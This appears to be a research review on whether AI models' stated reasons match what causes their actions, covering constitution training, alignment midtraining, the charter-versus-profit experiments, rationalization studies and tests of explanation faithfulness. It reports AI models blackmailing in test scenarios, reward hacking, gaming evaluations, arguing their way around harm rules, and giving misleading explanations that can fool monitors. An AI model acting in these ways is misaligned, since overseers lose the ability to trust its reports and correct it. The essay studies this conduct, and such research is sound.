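In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and explains why the people responsible for the grid should choose one. This dataset of about 3 million tokens (word fragments) worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples of resisted temptation. The conversations look nothing like the test scenarios, so the model can't have improved just by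 learning to recognize those scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct.

To prepare the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. But the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The transcripts about temptation have a similar problem. In one reply written under the added instructions, Claude plans to document the situation and object through proper channels. A model trained on such replies could learn what to do instead of cheating, as well as why it shouldn't cheat.

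These results are strong evidence that training on explained choices changes behaviour, and can change it far more than training on the choices alone. They are weaker evidence of what causes any single action. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often called it an "ethical gray area" and cited the goal they had been given. After training on the advice, the model considered five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles.

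The model's ethical argument against blackmail may have led it to refrain. But the loss on an explanation doesn't depend on what caused the action, so training may instead have made blackmail less likely and separately taught the model to write ethical arguments. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Reasons that the model at first only imitates could also come to influence its actions later, as Cushman argues happens with people's rationalizations.

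### Learning reasons from documents

Developers can also teach a model reasons before it learns to act as a chatbot. They have a language model write thousands of articles, reports and stories about an AI with certain values, then train the new model on them as if they were ordinary text. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning or, when done between pretraining and later training, alignment midtraining.

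Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many of them narrated a character's thoughts to show the reasons for its actions. The benefits of training on constitutional documents also lasted through later training by reward.

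OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much weaker effect. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, including their reasons for rejecting the wrong one. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose wrongly, and gave a third copy neither set. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. All three did about equally well on average when acting as agents.

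If documents with opposite lessons have similar effects, the reasons in them probably aren't the cause. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making AI misconduct a more prominent topic for the model. The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the OpenAI documents described fictional AIs rather than the model's own constitution. The OpenAI researchers also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasted through training that itself rewarded harmless behaviour.

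In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can teach a model a rule that no later example demonstrates. They invented a trading world in which a model chooses a crew for each voyage under a Charter of seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but later training examples required only five. On the other two clauses, the largest model followed the Charter 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a copy not trained on the documents. For a smaller model, the documents raised the rate only from 26 to 37 percent.

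These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of the two clauses in action with general descriptions of models obeying them. The documents therefore seem to have taught partly by example and less by explanation. This is a problem for developers who hope a model will apply a principle in situations they can't demonstrate.

### Reciting a reason without following it

Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures and amounts of constitutional text to check whether a model might memorize the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content. But more or better training text could have improved recall and conduct separately, so the correlation doesn't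 show that the models used what they recalled when they acted.

The same models gave answers that fitted the constitution better when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". This gap remained after the researchers added high-quality replies to the training, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn the constitution as facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to itself. The name also affected behavior in one research sabotage scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used another name.

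Baines and colleagues found a sharper split between reciting reasons and acting on them. They trained the largest model on documents that favoured following the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When they tested cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, replaced by ones that clearly favoured profit. The resulting model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

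The researchers also varied how much more the Charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest crew. As the price rose, the model trained without conflicting examples kept choosing the Charter's crew, while the model trained with them chose it less and less often. Price affected the second model's choices but apparently not the first's, although both spoke about the Charter in much the same way. If each model had explained its choices by citing the Charter, the explanation would often have been accurate for the first model and misleading for the second.

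In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues had a different model write out its reasoning and trained it by reward. In the training cases, the Charter and profit led to the same choice. In later cases where they conflicted, the model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow its options. Sometimes it quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the profitable crew.

A model can also defend a belief under pressure even if that belief doesn't affect its later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this using reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can run. Earlier research had found that learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave in unrelated ways, and that telling the model during training that such hacks are acceptable can prevent this.

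Before a model learned to reward hack, Jose and Stastny used about 56,000 documents to try to teach it that reward hacking helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when they questioned it directly, gave it hostile prompts or debated with it. Yet after it learned to reward hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across repeat runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read the documents. A short instruction in the training prompt did prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct.

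Documents worked better when they taught a new association. Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and models that later learned to reward hack adopted those stances. So what a model learns from documents can shape its later behavior. But in both cases the model appeared to have accepted the lesson, so its endorsement was a poor predictor of how the lesson would affect its behavior.

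### Three reasons for the same rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same rules but different reasons for following them. The rules are to never game an evaluation, to be honest, to prefer six listed cheeses to six others, to favour America, and to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm.

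The "bare rules" constitution gives no reasons. The "assigned rules" version says that the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The "value-grounded" version derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, it says the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The researchers included cheese preferences because the original model didn't prefer the listed cheeses, which made the effect of training easy to see.

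They trained each model on documents about its constitution, then on sample answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a judge model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was helpful and broke no rule, and 0 otherwise. For the assigned-rules and value-grounded models, two of the 58 prompts in each training step asked the model why it behaved as it did. The judge withheld the reward if the answer gave a different reason from the one in the constitution. The judge was given only the final answer, so a model could earn the reward by stating the constitution's reason even if it didn't act on that reason.

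After this training, all three models almost always chose a listed cheese over an unlisted one and an American company over a foreign one. After each choice, the researchers asked a question such as "Why?" The models' answers about preferring Monterey Jack to Époisses, a French cheese, were typical.

| Constitution | Stated reason for choosing Monterey Jack |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | The model is a fan of it, and it is mild and melts well |
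| Assigned rules | Rule 3 of its constitution assigns the preference |
| Value-grounded rules | Choosing it keeps money and jobs in America |

The bare-rules model's answer is especially suspicious because a language model has never tasted cheese, and the constitution ruled out taste as a reason for its preference. The other two models recited the reasons they had learned, but that isn't enough to show that those reasons produced the choice.

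If loyalty to America really supported the value-grounded model's taste in cheese, weakening the loyalty should weaken the taste too. Later training happened to provide a rough test. In a set of control runs, the researchers continued training the assigned-rules and value-grounded models by reward, without rewarding any harmful answers. In four of these runs, the judge still rewarded obedience to the constitution, yet the models ended up choosing the American company only 19 to 52 percent of the time. They still chose the listed cheese at least 90 percent of the time.

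Two of those four runs used the value-grounded model, and one of the two started from a version that had almost always chosen American companies, so this version lost much of its preference for American companies but kept its preference for the listed cheeses. The cheese preference probably didn't depend on a general loyalty to America, even though the model had explained it that way. The model may have learned the list of cheeses directly and learned the patriotic explanation alongside it.

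This is an inference from a side result, and other explanations are possible. A model might stop recommending American companies to business customers but still favor American dairies. The value-grounded constitution suggests a more direct test, because it says the model would rate a disliked cheese higher if production moved to Wisconsin. Khursheed and colleagues don't report trying this. The cheese preference could also weaken under other training. In one run that taught the assigned-rules model to reward hack, the preference fell to 46 percent.

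### Training a model to break its rules

Khursheed and colleagues next trained the models to break the rule against harm. They rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded the models for answering them, while penalizing answers to the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8 percent. The models trained on constitutions reached 60 percent. After 120 steps, their rate was nearly as high as the original's, which was 92 percent. When the researchers rewarded obedience to the constitution on the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was still 65 percent.

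To test whether the harm rule had caused the slower rise, the researchers trained another model on the bare rules with that rule removed. It reached 59 percent after 60 steps, about the same as the models with the rule. Like them, it had also refused almost all the rewritten requests before the harmful training. A model that cites its harm rule when refusing such a request may therefore not have needed the rule to refuse. The rule could still have contributed, since OpenAI's original safety training and the new rule may each have been enough to produce a refusal.

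The reason for the rules made little difference to how harmful the models became, except when the constitution judge scored only the plain requests. After 60 steps of that training, the assigned-rules model gave harmful answers to 25 to 31 percent of the mathematical requests, depending on the run, compared with 45 to 65 percent for the other two models.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The assigned-rules model then cheated on 52 percent of one set of impossible tasks, compared with 13 percent for the value-grounded model. Repeat runs varied so much that they don't count this as a real difference, though the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

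These results contrast with earlier work by Li and colleagues. According to Khursheed and colleagues, that work found that explaining the values behind rules makes a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. The results may differ because Li and colleagues tested models that hadn't been rewarded in training for breaking the rules.

Training on a constitution did change how the models reasoned before they gave harmful answers. By the end of the harmful training, 92 percent of these models' harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model, which often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. The paper's title comes from a model that reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was only a small weapon.

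In another request, a user asked how to use stolen credit card details without being caught. The assigned-rules model reasoned that helping would comply with Rule 5 because this was a "non-lethal crime", although the rule also forbids helping with crimes that injure others. The value-grounded model reasoned that the user was only asking for an analysis. The published excerpt of its reasoning doesn't mention trust in American AI, the main reason its constitution gives for avoiding harm. In general, all three models argued their way around the rule about equally often and in similar ways.

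Part of the gap between 92 and 34 percent is because models trained on a constitution considered the problem more often. In about 86 percent of their harmful answers, they called the request harmful or asked whether they should answer, compared with 24 percent for the original model. But even when their reasoning raised the issue, they narrowed the rule to exclude the request about 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the original.

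These arguments look like rationalizations. The original model gave harmful answers about as often while making far fewer such arguments, and the reward for a harmful answer depended only on the answer, not on the reasoning. Most likely, the reward trained all the models to comply, and those that had learned a constitution then had more rules to explain away.

The models' written reasoning still had some influence on their actions. In another test, the researchers began each model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution, and compared this with an opening that only restated the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 pairs, and in 524 of those the model refused only after the opening about the constitution. Even so, most of the effect of the harmful training remained.

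These findings come from one model, which the researchers trained only once on each constitution, so a difference between two constitutions might reflect chance variation between training runs. They also studied only what the models wrote and did, so they have no internal evidence of which reasons were active. The reward was unusually consistent too, because half the prompts in each training step were in mathematical form and harmful answers to those always earned credit. However, models have also argued around rules outside such experiments. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems, arguing that they were simulated.

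Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had already found similar behaviour when the constitution was in the prompt. They used rewards to train Llama 3 8B in five settings. It learned to answer harmful requests in one, and to prefer risky options, safe options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards in the others. They then gave it a constitution with the opposite instructions. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less, and a larger model rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated. One model produced the argument that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into fighting racism.

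Motivated reasoning also appeared in choices between risky and safe options, where neither answer is inherently harmful, so it isn't limited to excuses for harmful behaviour. A model trained to prefer safety argued for the safe option even when the constitution called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risk argued for the risky option when the constitution called for safety. In both cases, the model's conclusions increasingly followed the earlier reward rather than the principles it was supposed to apply.

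The main prompt made motivated reasoning easier to produce, because it asked the model for its preferred answer before the model worked through the constitution. Howe and Carroll also tried a prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. The models then obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less steadily. They ran each experiment only once, on about 60 test questions. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and agreed to within one point on 46. But both the researcher and the judge could see the conclusion of the reasoning, and an argument for disobeying may have looked biased to them partly because of its conclusion.

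### An accurate record of biased reasoning

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model could write down its reasoning accurately and still mislead a reader, because the reasoning was biased toward a conclusion the model already favoured.

Suppose reward has made the refund assistant reluctant to pay large claims, but the shop's instructions say to pay for any damage. A customer sends a photograph of a torn lining in a 240-dollar coat. The assistant writes that the tear is "wear rather than damage" and refuses the claim. It may have classified the tear that way before deciding, and it might have paid if it had called the tear damage. If so, the classification was a cause of the refusal, and the assistant's explanation was accurate and not a post hoc rationalization.

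But the assistant might have classified the same tear as damage if the coat had cost 50 dollars. A manager who reads the explanation learns a real step in the decision but not that the price influenced it, and will wrongly expect the assistant to treat similar tears the same way whatever the coat costs. Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors, which sometimes approve an action after reading the model's argument for it, even though they would have flagged the action on its own.

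## Do familiar words hide what a model is doing?

A model may apply a familiar word differently from the people who read it, as the refund assistant did when it counted a tear as "wear" only because the coat was expensive. Sometimes the model responds to a pattern that has no human name. Suppose the assistant refuses claims with a certain mix of order history, phrasing and price that was correlated with fraud in its training data. The nearest word for that pattern might be "suspicious", but a customer would take this to mean they had done something that looked dishonest.

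In other cases, a familiar word is broad enough to fit many causes. If a model refuses a customer's claim because paying it would be "unfair", the cause could be that the shop has turned away similar claims, that this customer claims too often, or that someone else has a better case for the money. A manager who reads only "unfair" can't tell which of these facts would have to be different for the decision to change.

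### Missing words and broad words

Game-playing programs provide examples of concepts that people have no words for. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the program may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people still don't understand. A commentator could call the move "creative", but that describes the commentator's reaction rather than the pattern. People can sometimes learn such concepts. Other researchers found unfamiliar chess concepts in the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

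"Sycophancy", the usual word for a model's tendency to please its user, seems too broad. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user to please them, agreeing because the user is right, and flattering the user are functionally independent inside models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that sycophantic behaviour can arise from warmth, approval-seeking or avoidance of conflict, but this hypothesis still needs testing. A model's admission that its reply was sycophantic may therefore be correct without showing a developer what to fix.

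### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to machines, some only to people, and even those that seem shared would probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages researchers to think that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, while a new name would remind them to look for differences.

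They propose building a shared vocabulary of new words, or neologisms, and demonstrate one way to do it. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add an embedding for a new word, use the word in prompts, and adjust only that embedding until the prompts lead to the replies they want. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

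In one experiment, researchers asked a small Gemma model from Google to "ensure" that a reply was between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. None of its replies to the test questions were the requested length. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on replies of the right length, many more were. The original request was already clear in English, so the new word corrected the model's habits rather than filling a gap in the language.

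The researchers used another new word to request diverse replies. They trained it on replies by a stronger model that had seen up to four earlier replies and had to write a different one. They then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma chose 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses would find a randomly selected number only about 20 percent of the time, whereas ten random guesses would find it 69 percent of the time. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

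Unlike those two words, which convey a human wish to a machine, a third was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own replies, then trained a word to produce the kind of reply it scored highly. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this new sense, but refused to give any recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of reply 3.8 and the second kind 3.2, apparently out of 5. The gap is small, but the refusal reveals something about what Gemma's scores penalize.

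### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further by asking a model to explain its new words in ordinary language. They trained words for seven behaviours in a later Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. The examples were replies that showed the behaviour without describing it. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms and, separately, asked it twelve open-ended questions, such as what characterizes replies of this kind. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one description.

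A description like this could be made up, so the researchers checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. A good description should change the model's behaviour in the same way as the word did. The table gives the results for six of the behaviours. A score of 0 means the model behaved as usual, and 100 means it matched the training examples.

| Behaviour | New word | Full description | Most common synonym |
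|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence replies | 98 | 98 | 86 ("statement") |
| Short replies | 105 | 110 | 36 ("exact") |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 ("unmatched") |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 ("ineffective") |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 ("small") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 ("solitary") |

Across all seven behaviours, the new words averaged 92, the full descriptions 83 and the most common synonyms 25. Ordinary language can evidently capture much of what a model has learned, if the description is long enough. This is encouraging for models' stated reasons in general, because nobody had taught the model what to say about the new words.

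The 83 overstates how well the model described itself, though. Gemini wrote the final descriptions, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it based the one for "like" partly on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, not only on Gemma's account of itself. A description can also produce the right score while being wrong about the behaviour. The one for wrong answers included instructions to be unhelpful, cut answers short or reply with a random string of characters. A random string counts as a wrong answer even if the new word never led to replies like that.

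Many of the synonyms seem to reflect how the researchers set up the new words. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The new word for short replies started as "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for the use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". In these cases, the model seems to have listed words similar to the starting word instead of describing the behaviour it had since learned.

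In an early experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence replies. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people would see as unrelated but that has the same effect on models. A person might guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out, so the meaning may not be entirely alien. Still, few readers who saw "lack" given as a reason would take it to mean "brief".

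### Named units that carry something extra

Some researchers have built familiar words into a model to try to guarantee that the words describe its decisions. The first part of a concept bottleneck model scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, from 0 to 1 on each of a list of human concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". The second part receives only those scores and predicts the species. People can also change a score, so a radiologist who sees bone spurs in an X-ray could raise a similar model's score for them and check whether its diagnosis changes.

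This design does not rule out label-fitting. The prediction has to pass through the named concepts, but their scores can carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) reviews years of evidence for leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict that a person is male.

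A score can leak extra information even when it is correct. Suppose the shop builds a bottleneck model with one concept, "unfair to other customers", and counts any score above 0.5 as a yes. Human reviewers agree that paying either of the claims below would be unfair. The second part of the model has learned to refuse a claim when the score is above 0.9.

| Claim | Reviewers' view | Score for "unfair" | What the manager sees | Decision |
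|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 dollars | Unfair | 0.97 | Unfair | Refuse |
| 180 dollars | Unfair | 0.71 | Unfair | Pay |

The "unfair" score is right both times, so an audit of the concept would find no mistakes. But the score's decimals also encode the claim amount, which determines whether the model pays. If the manager set the score for the 180-dollar claim to 1, merely confirming the "unfair" already on the screen, the model would switch from paying to refusing. The score would even pass a simple counterfactual test, because the model would pay the 240-dollar claim if the manager set its score to 0. The score does cause the refusal, but the label "unfair" doesn't reveal that the amount made the score high enough.

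Write *C* for the true value of the concept, *Ĉ* for the model's score and *Y* for the decision it is learning to predict. The score leaks information about the decision if

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*)

Here the symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the shop has 100 past claims that reviewers all called unfair, and it refused 50 and paid 50. The true value is "yes" every time, so it gives no information about the decision, and the right-hand side is 0. If the score is always above 0.9 for the refused claims and below 0.9 for the paid ones, the score determines the decision, and the left-hand side is 1 bit.

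Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make predictions worse and often improves them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) checks for signs of leakage by measuring how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible from the true concepts alone. When developers train the two parts together, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes, the first part can learn whatever scores help the second. Developers can instead train the second part separately on the true concept values, so that it never learns to use any extra information in the scores.

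Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second part sees it. In the shop's model, both claims would then score 1, so the scores would no longer contain the amount. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary scores can still leak information, though the leakage is weaker.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one trained model of each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the final prediction, two richer designs scored about twice that, and a fourth scored only 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it based its predictions on the image instead of its concepts.

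Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets the missing information another way. He argues that a model with leakage can still respond properly to human corrections if developers train it to predict well when people supply all the concepts. This is a good case for letting a model use more than its named concepts, but someone who reads only the names still won't learn what else affected the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, and adds that when the list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage.

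### The case for familiar words

People can check an explanation that uses familiar words. If the refund assistant cites a missing receipt, the customer can send one and see whether the decision changes. When GPT-5.2 cited a principle against active measures and then broke it, readers understood the principle and could see the contradiction, which unfamiliar wording would have hidden.

Familiar words can also restrain later conduct, as C. Wright Mills thought people's vocabularies of motive do. When an assistant cites fairness to explain a refusal, it gives customers a reason to compare their cases. But each customer sees only their own refusal, so the developer comes under pressure only if somebody makes the comparison.

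Models have also been trained on far more examples of old words than of new ones. "Unfair" appears throughout pretraining text, in arguments, court reports and novels, where people apply the word to hard cases and dispute each other's use of it. Hewitt and colleagues' new words had 2,100 examples each. Models can also struggle with recently coined words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites earlier work in which replacing one word with a new near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

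Ordinary language can supply the meaning of a new word. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained the embedding of a new word using only text that defined "hallucination", a model's false statements. The model hallucinated more when a prompt used the word and less when a prompt negated it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long enough description could probably convey any concept without a new word. But they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

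In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use familiar words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it learned from. They don't define most ethical terms, and unless they specify otherwise, they intend such a term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". They think people can act well without first settling what "goodness" is, and hope the same is true of Claude.

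The constitution separately asks that Claude's visible reasoning "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior". Claude may explore ideas freely while it reasons, but its final reply shouldn't contradict its completed reasoning. A model could meet the request about ordinary meanings but fail this one if it used "unfair" in the ordinary sense to explain refusals it made because of the amount. Askell and colleagues present both requests as aims and acknowledge that training may not always achieve what they intend.

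Normal usage of a word also leaves room for disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 conflicts between values. It found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording in developers' specifications. The models broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the cases where they disagreed most. Two models could therefore both cite "fairness" with something like sincerity and still treat the same customer differently.

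### What a new word can fix

New words could help with both kinds of mismatch. If researchers found the mix of order history, phrasing and price that the refund assistant responds to, they could name it, and managers would no longer mistake it for ordinary suspicion. They could also replace "unfair" with separate terms for inconsistent treatment and for too many claims by one customer. Even a meaningless name might make readers more careful, because they wouldn't assume they already understood it.

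None of this connects the word to the cause of a particular action. Suppose the shop coins "overcap" for refusals caused by the amount claimed, and trains a new assistant on past refusals with that label. If every expensive claim in the training data also lacked a receipt, the assistant might learn to refuse claims without receipts and then write "overcap". Its explanations would match the training labels perfectly even though the missing receipts caused its refusals. This could happen as easily with a new word as with a familiar one.

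The neologism experiments don't show otherwise, because they tested words in a user's request. The new word did affect the reply there, which the researchers could confirm by removing it. Hewitt and colleagues didn't allow their model to write the new words, so it never used one to explain its actions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether it helps people and models communicate. A manager would first have to learn the word "overcap". To find out whether it was the real reason for a refusal, they would still have to change the amount and see what the assistant did, just as with "fairness".

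## Which tests of behaviour show that a label is tied to the cause?

The most direct check on a stated reason is a counterfactual test. In an invented example, the shop's manager collects 100 claims for more than 200 dollars that the refund assistant refused, each time citing "fairness to other customers". The manager makes two edited copies of every file. One adds a record showing that the shop has paid all similar claims in full, which removes the fairness concern. The other lowers the claim to 180 dollars and changes nothing else.

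| Version of the files | Claims refused | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | |
| Fairness concern removed | 97 | 3 points |
| Amount cut to 180 dollars | 8 | 92 points |

If the assistant had refused these claims for fairness, it should have paid most of them once paying was fair, but it paid only three. Cutting the amount to 180 dollars reversed 92 decisions, so the amount caused nearly all the refusals. The eight claims it still refused presumably had some other problem, such as a missing receipt.

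Even the 3 points may be due to chance. The manager picked only files that the assistant had refused, so random variation could lower the number of refusals but not raise it. The manager should also run the original files a second time. If the assistant refuses 98 of them, the effect of fairness shrinks to 1 point and the effect of the amount to 90. The sample of 100 is also small, so a count of 3 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 8 percent.

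The test could also have missed a real concern for fairness, because the amount alone was enough for a refusal. To check, the manager can remove the fairness concern from the 180-dollar copies too. If refusals then drop from eight to one, fairness decided seven of the cheaper claims. In the original versions of those seven, either fairness or the amount would have been enough for a refusal, so citing only fairness would be incomplete rather than false.

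### Scoring many reasons at once

The manager already suspected that the amount mattered, but *Walk the Talk?*, by Katie Matton and colleagues, describes a method for finding influential features when nobody knows which ones to test. It opens with a simple counterfactual test. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who liked helping people and was good at solving problems. The model preferred the woman in 74 of 100 answers. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else, and the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100.

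Changing the genders cut the younger candidate's share from 74 to 30 percent. No explanation in either version mentioned gender. Most mentioned skills or personality, and more than 60 percent mentioned age, which the model could use to justify either choice. In one explanation it favoured the younger woman for her energy, and in another it favoured the older woman for her life experience.

The general method uses a second model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question, meaning the separate pieces of information that might affect the answer. GPT-4o then rewrites the question for each concept, either removing the information or replacing it. The researchers collect 50 answers to the original question and 50 to each rewritten version. The effect of a concept is the average, over its rewritten versions, of

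D(P(answer | rewritten question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match. GPT-4o also reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one credits with influencing the answer. A mere mention doesn't count, since an explanation may bring up gender only to dismiss it. The score for a question is then

*F* = correlation(effects of the concepts, share of explanations crediting each concept)

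A score near 1 means the explanations credit concepts in proportion to their effects. A negative score means they tend to credit the concepts that mattered least. A single question has only a few concepts, so the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts and questions.

The refund files illustrate the score, with effects measured in percentage points instead of D. Suppose the manager also tests the colour of the coat and finds no effect. The effects of fairness, amount and colour are then 3, 92 and 0, while the explanations always credit fairness and never credit the amount or the colour. The correlation is about −0.47. If the assistant had always credited only the amount, the correlation would have been almost exactly 1.

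Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from a test of social bias, most of them deliberately ambiguous, and 30 from a medical licensing exam.

| Model | Score on social bias questions | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models is uncertain, because the plausible range for GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1.00. It is clearer that explanations were much less reliable when the evidence left room for several answers. On five social bias questions that the text plainly answered, such as who stayed in a car, all three models scored 0.95.

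One of the ambiguous questions describes two men helping at a bake sale. A rich man is checking the oven temperature, a low-income man is asking for help with the measurements, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations attributed this to the men's actions, which were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model frequently picked the man asking for help. The men's actions were just as ambiguous in that version, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the model declined to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers, influenced the model in a way its explanations didn't reveal. Much as in the refund case, the model gave a respectable reason for declining and left out the feature that made the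 difference.

The score can also be high when nothing in the question mattered much. Another question asks whether a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook is productive. The three edits barely changed Claude's answers, with effects of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. In its explanations, Claude always attributed its answers to what the two people were doing, which happened to have the largest effect, and it scored 0.82. A correlation compares the pattern of the effects and ignores their size, so a reader needs to see the effects as well as the score.

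Sometimes a model says that a concern influenced its answer when the concern seems to have had no effect. *Walk the Talk?* describes a question about which of two people, a Black man and a White woman, was trying to buy drugs. Claude said that race and gender influenced its answer in 54 percent of its explanations, often adding that it didn't want to reinforce stereotypes. It declined to answer just as often when the researchers removed race and gender. This doesn't show that the concern about stereotypes was a rationalization, because the question gave too little evidence to choose either person anyway. The concern might have been enough to make Claude decline even with better evidence. A fairer test would be to strengthen the evidence against one person and check whether mentioning race then made Claude decline.

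### When an edit changes the wrong thing

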